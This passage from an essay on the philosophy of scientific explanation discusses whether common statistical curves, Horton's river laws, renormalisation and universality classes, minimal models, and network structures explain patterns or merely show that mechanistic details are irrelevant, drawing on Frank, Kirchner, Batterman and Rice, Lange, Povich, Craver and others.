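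### What survives aggregation

The biologist Steven Frank extends this reasoning to other common curves. Frank (2009), in *The Common Patterns of Nature*, argues that when many small processes combine, their separate effects mostly cancel, and the result is as random as it can be given the little information that survives. He measures randomness by *entropy*,

H = −Σ p log p

which is largest when the probabilities are spread as evenly as possible. If all that survives is the average of some quantity f(x), the distribution with the highest entropy has the form

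p(x) ∝ e^(−λf(x))

where the constant λ depends on that average. (Frank includes a further factor for the scale of measurement, which does not change the types of curve below.)

| What survives | f(x) | Resulting curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | x | Exponential |
| Average squared distance from the mean | (x − mean)² | Bell curve |
| Average logarithm of size, above some minimum | ln x | Power law, because e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ) |

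Frank concludes that a model's match to one of these curves "tells us little about how likely that generative mechanism was" to be the real cause. For example, several non-random processes can cancel out and leave the same number of events in each area or period as pure chance would, yet biologists often take such a match as evidence that the events were random. Frank thinks departures from the common curves are more informative, because something must have prevented the usual cancelling.

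Frank's argument works better for the bell curve than for power laws. The central limit theorem shows why only the mean and the spread are preserved when many quantities are added, but a power law still needs a reason why the average logarithm is preserved. Frank says this is natural when only ratios matter, as when each disturbance changes a quantity by some percentage. But he also notes that multiplying many such changes often gives a log-normal distribution. Getting a power law requires something else, such as the random stopping in the savings accounts example.

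One version of the central limit theorem gives power-law tails. It applies when the quantities being added vary so much that one of them can outweigh all the rest. But those quantities must already have power-law tails, and their sum has the same exponent, so the theorem does not explain where the power law came from.

Frank's formula also leaves the value of the exponent open. If L is the smallest size, the exponent is

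1 + 1/(average of ln(x/L))

For the earlier savings accounts and the network that grows by preferential attachment, this average is 0.5, so both have an exponent of 3. The formula does not show what sets the average in either case.

### Horton's laws

Geologists had to confront a similar problem with rivers. In 1945 the American engineer Robert Horton described regularities in how streams join, which geologists now usually state in terms of *stream order*. A stream with no tributaries has order 1. Where two streams of the same order meet, the stream below them has the next order up. If a smaller stream joins one of higher order, the order of the larger stream stays the same. Horton's law of stream numbers is then

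N(w) = R^(Ω − w)

where N(w) is the number of streams of order w, Ω is the highest order in the network and R is a constant, often between 3 and 5. If R = 4 and Ω = 4, there are 64 streams of order 1, then 16, 4 and 1. Similar laws state that the average length of a stream and the area it drains grow by a constant factor from one order to the next.

Some geologists took Horton's laws as a sign of particular erosion processes, and others as a sign that river networks form by chance. Kirchner (1993), in *Statistical inevitability of Horton's laws*, rejects both inferences because the laws "describe virtually all possible networks".

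The ranking system causes part of this. It takes at least two streams of one order to make a stream of the next, so the number of streams must fall by at least half at every step. A very irregular network might have 40 streams of order 1, three of order 2 and one of order 3. The first ratio is about 13 and the second is 3, so R is far from constant. Yet the logarithms of the three numbers still have a correlation of −0.97 with stream order, and someone who looked only at how straight the graph was could easily conclude that the river obeys Horton's law.

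Kirchner's result is a good explanation of why rivers obey Horton's laws, even though it doesn't involve erosion. It also makes the laws much less interesting. Unlike the central limit theorem, which describes how totals behave, Horton's laws seem to reflect mostly the way geologists rank streams.

Other features of rivers may still provide evidence about how rivers form. The review *Channel networks* argues that the possible networks draining an area are not all equally likely. A statistic that differs between likely and unlikely networks could therefore provide such evidence.

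### How renormalisation works

Systems made of different materials can behave alike at large scales, which physicists call *universality*. A liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable at a critical temperature. As they approach it, the difference between their densities shrinks roughly as the 0.33 power of the remaining temperature gap. Many magnets lose their magnetisation with about the same exponent as they warm towards their own critical temperature.

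*Renormalisation* is a way to find which details matter for such behaviour. Physicists repeatedly replace each small group of parts with a single averaged part, and check which differences between systems grow and which disappear.

A forest fire makes a simple example. Divide a forest into hexagonal plots, each of which is wooded with probability p and otherwise bare, and suppose that fire spreads only between neighbouring wooded plots. Now group the plots into blocks of three that all touch one another. If at least two of the three are wooded, fire can cross the block, so count the whole block as wooded. The probability of this is

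p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Treat the blocks as new plots and repeat.

| Original plots in each block | p starts at 0.45 | p starts at 0.50 | p starts at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 27 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 243 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 2,187 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

From far enough away, forests that start at tree densities of 0.55 and 0.70 both look completely wooded. The difference between them doesn't affect whether a fire can cross. Only a forest at exactly 0.50 looks the same at every scale.

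The calculation also gives the exponent ν for the typical width of a wooded patch, which grows as (0.5 − p)^(−ν) just below the threshold. Each round of grouping divides widths, measured in blocks, by √3 and multiplies the distance from the threshold by 1.5, so 1.5^ν = √3 and ν is about 1.35. The exact value is 4/3. The calculation is slightly off because the blocks sometimes join patches that do not touch.

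If the plots are square instead of hexagonal, the threshold rises to about 0.59, but the exponent is still 4/3. The shape of the plots therefore helps explain the threshold but not the exponent. Physicists say that systems belong to the same *universality class* if renormalisation takes them to the same end point.

### Minimal models

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice built a theory of explanation on this idea in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). Their main example is a computer model of a fluid. Particles move around a hexagonal grid, one step at a time, in one of six directions. When particles collide and their momentum adds up to zero, they turn by 60 degrees. No real liquid works like this, but the flow looks realistic when averaged over thousands of particles and steps. In a pipe, it is fastest in the middle and slows towards the wall along a parabola, so halfway to the wall it moves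 at three quarters of its top speed.

Renormalisation suggests that the grid and real fluids share three features. Particles affect only their neighbours, the number of particles and their total momentum stay the same, and the fluid has no preferred direction. Batterman and Rice deny that these shared features make the model explanatory. They think an explanation must also show why the features are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant and why such different fluids share them.

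They make the same argument about a model from biology. Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 why many species have about as many males as females. Every child has one father and one mother, so if males are rarer, each male has more children on average than each female. Parents who tend to have sons then have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer rare. If a son takes twice the resources to raise that a daughter does, the balance shifts to two daughters for every son. The explanation doesn't depend on how the species finds mates or what its genes are.

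### Lange's reply

Marc Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises three objections:

1. If the grid explains the behaviour of water because both belong to the same universality class, water should explain the behaviour of the grid equally well. Scientists never argue that way.
2. Belonging to the same class is itself a common feature, so Batterman and Rice seem to rely on the kind of account they reject.
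3. An explanation can cite a symmetry without explaining why the symmetry exists.

In *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, McKenna defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that Lange has mistaken what they want to explain. They want to explain why the grid, water and many other fluids behave alike, not to use the grid to explain water. The explanation of that shared behavior gives us a reason to trust the grid.

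This answers the first objection but is less convincing against the third. We may well need to know why the details are irrelevant before we trust a crude model, but having a reason to trust a model is different from explaining what it models.

In *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, Povich (2016) argues that we can explain why apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope by saying that they are roughly round, without explaining why colour makes no difference or why so many things are round. He adds that if every fact in an explanation needed its own explanation, we could never finish explaining anything.

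Povich also argues that renormalisation shows *that* details are irrelevant, not *why*. This seems too harsh for the forest, where we can watch the grouping remove the difference between 0.55 and 0.70, and Povich admits that the distinction is blurry for fluids. His argument is stronger for liquid crystals. Many have rod-shaped molecules that line up, which gives the liquid a preferred direction, so the ordinary equations for fluids do not fit. To find out whether a liquid belongs to the class, we have to learn something about its parts.

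A later defence of the idea, *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, argues that scientists often look for a minimal model in the same class as many real systems instead of trying to model a shared mechanism. That seems true of physicists who study fluids, but they are justified in ignoring molecules because they have established a few facts about how molecules behave. Someone who assigns cities or brains to a universality class because of one exponent has not yet established comparable facts about the parts of those systems.

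### Minds, codes and bridges

Other critics object to the mapping requirement, under which the elements of a model must correspond to parts of the mechanism. Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, defends models that explain what a person can do without identifying any part of the brain. One such model, ALCOVE, describes how people sort things into categories. It stores every example it has met as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as size and colour. The similarity of a new item to a stored one falls exponentially with the distance between them. If an animal is at distance 1 from two remembered cats and at distance 2 from one remembered dog, the simplest version gives the probability of calling it a cat as

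2e^(−1) / (2e^(−1) + e^(−2)) = 0.84

A rival model, SUSTAIN, stores averages of similar examples instead. Weiskopf argues that psychologists can test such models and turn one from a guess into a well-supported account, even if nothing in the brain corresponds neatly to its components.

Evidence about a model need not come from anatomy. The mistake 8 × 4 = 28 suggests that people recall products from memory, whatever part of the brain does the recalling. But this evidence concerns a process inside the person, and a slide rule with the same record of correct answers does not have that process. The evidence therefore supports a looser form of the mapping requirement, in which the parts may be memories and steps instead of cells.

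Craver's supporters also have to explain why some accurate mappings are useless. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall imagines a model that cuts a nerve cell into four quarters. A signal changes the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on until the last releases its chemicals. Each quarter exists and causes a change in the next, but nobody would publish this as an explanation. We can use the model to answer a few questions, such as what happens if someone cuts the cell in half, but none about sodium or poisons. Counting the questions we can answer with a model therefore seems a better way to grade it than checking whether its parts exist.

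In 2014 the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued that some models in neuroscience explain by showing why a computation is useful. Her case rests on *efficient coding*, the idea that nerve cells make good use of their limited range of firing rates to carry information. One common computation is *normalisation*. In a simple version,

response = D / (s + N)

where D is the cell's own input, N is the combined activity of a group of cells around it and s is a constant. With D = 10, N = 40 and s = 1, the response is 0.244. If the whole scene becomes twice as intense, D and N both double and the response hardly changes, at 0.247. If only D doubles, the response doubles too. The cell therefore signals how its input compares with its neighbours' and does not waste its range on overall brightness.

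Neuroscientists have found normalisation in systems as different as a fruit fly's sense of smell and mammalian vision, and the circuits that produce it appear to differ. Chirimuuta concludes that no single circuit can explain why it is so widespread. This is a good argument, but a computation's usefulness alone does not explain why brains perform it. Evolution or learning must also have favoured it, and that causal claim needs the sort of evidence on Brandon's checklist for adaptations.

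The structure of a network can also explain a pattern. Eighteenth-century Königsberg had four areas of land joined by seven bridges, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Walking through an area uses two bridges, one to enter and one to leave. An area with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends, so there can be at most two such areas. Königsberg had four, with 5, 3, 3 and 3 bridges, so the walk was impossible. Removing any one bridge would have left only two such areas and made the walk possible.

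This explanation correctly predicts the effect of an intervention, although the walk is impossible because of arithmetic and not because of anything the bridges do to walkers. Responding to claims about network explanations in 2016, Craver argued that whether network models explain depends on what someone wants to explain, how the model applies to the system and which relations count as explanatory. The Internet maps support his view. If a router really joins four chains, its position explains why the network breaks up without it. The same mathematics explains nothing if the hub is only an artifact of traceroute.

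Craver and Povich also point out that the arithmetic supports inferences in both directions. If somebody crossed every bridge once, we could infer that at most two areas had an odd number of bridges. But the walk would not explain why the city had built them that way, just as a shadow does not explain the height of the flagpole that casts it. So mathematics alone cannot determine which fact explains the other.

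### What the pattern depends on

Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, proposes a broader account that keeps part of Craver's. A model explains a pattern if it gives approximately true information about what the pattern depends on. The pattern often depends on a mechanism, but it can also depend on something nobody would call a cause. He thinks the mapping requirement is too strong because a model can give useful information about a mechanism without describing its parts, for example by showing what the mechanism is not like.

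One of his examples is Kleiber's law, under which an animal's energy use grows roughly as the 3/4 power of its mass. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another would use about 1,000 times as much energy. In one well-known but disputed theory, the exponent is d/(d + 1), where d is the number of dimensions in which the body's supply network spreads. If so, completely flat animals should have an exponent of 2/3. Experimenters can't make a living animal completely flat, but in this theory the exponent still depends on the number of dimensions.

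This account fits the earlier cases well. The bell curve depends on many small, fairly independent effects adding up. The forest's exponent depends on the number of dimensions, not on the shape of the plots. Balmer's formula still doesn't explain hydrogen's wavelengths, because it doesn't show what they depend on.

The bell curve alone shows that the mapping requirement is too narrow as a general test of whether a model explains. This is less of a problem for Craver than it may seem, because he allowed for other kinds of explanation.

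### The price of such an explanation

If a model explains a pattern by showing that the details of the mechanism are irrelevant, the pattern cannot be evidence for a particular mechanism. For example, if two rules belong to the same universality class and theory predicts the same exponent for both, the likelihood ratio is 1, so measuring the exponent cannot favour either rule.

When the aphids' walks are pooled, the tail of the distribution depends only on the lowest stopping rates, so many different populations would show a power law. To explain why the exponent has the value it does in these aphids, we would still need to find the mechanism that makes some of them so unlikely to stop.

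The central limit theorem helps explain why the heights of adults in one country form a bell curve, but not why South Korean women became about 20 centimetres taller over the twentieth century. We need to know about food and disease to explain that increase.

Horton's ranking does not determine the exponent in Hack's law, which states that the length of a river's main stream grows as a power of the area it drains. If large basins had the same shape as small ones, the exponent would be 0.5, and a basin with 100 times the area would have a main stream 10 times as long. John Hack's measurements in 1957 gave an exponent of about 0.6, which makes the main stream about 16 times as long, so large basins tend to be more elongated. A simple model in which streams wander downhill at random gives 2/3, or about 22 times as long. The exponent can therefore be evidence against some models, though it varies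 among real rivers. *Geometry of River Networks* (Dodds, 2000) reports significant deviations from the scaling laws, so local geology may matter as well.

An article quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2026) describes simulations that aim to show how rivers come to follow Hack's law. Water runs downhill and erodes the rock. Small irregularities give some channels more water, so they cut deeper and collect even more. A growing stream can break through to its neighbour and capture its water, so the growing stream becomes longer and the neighbour shrinks or disappears. This is a proposed mechanism, and matching an exponent near 0.6 would show only that it is possible. But stream captures leave traces, such as dry gaps in ridges where the captured stream once flowed. Geologists can look for these gaps and estimate whether captures happened often enough to stretch the basins.
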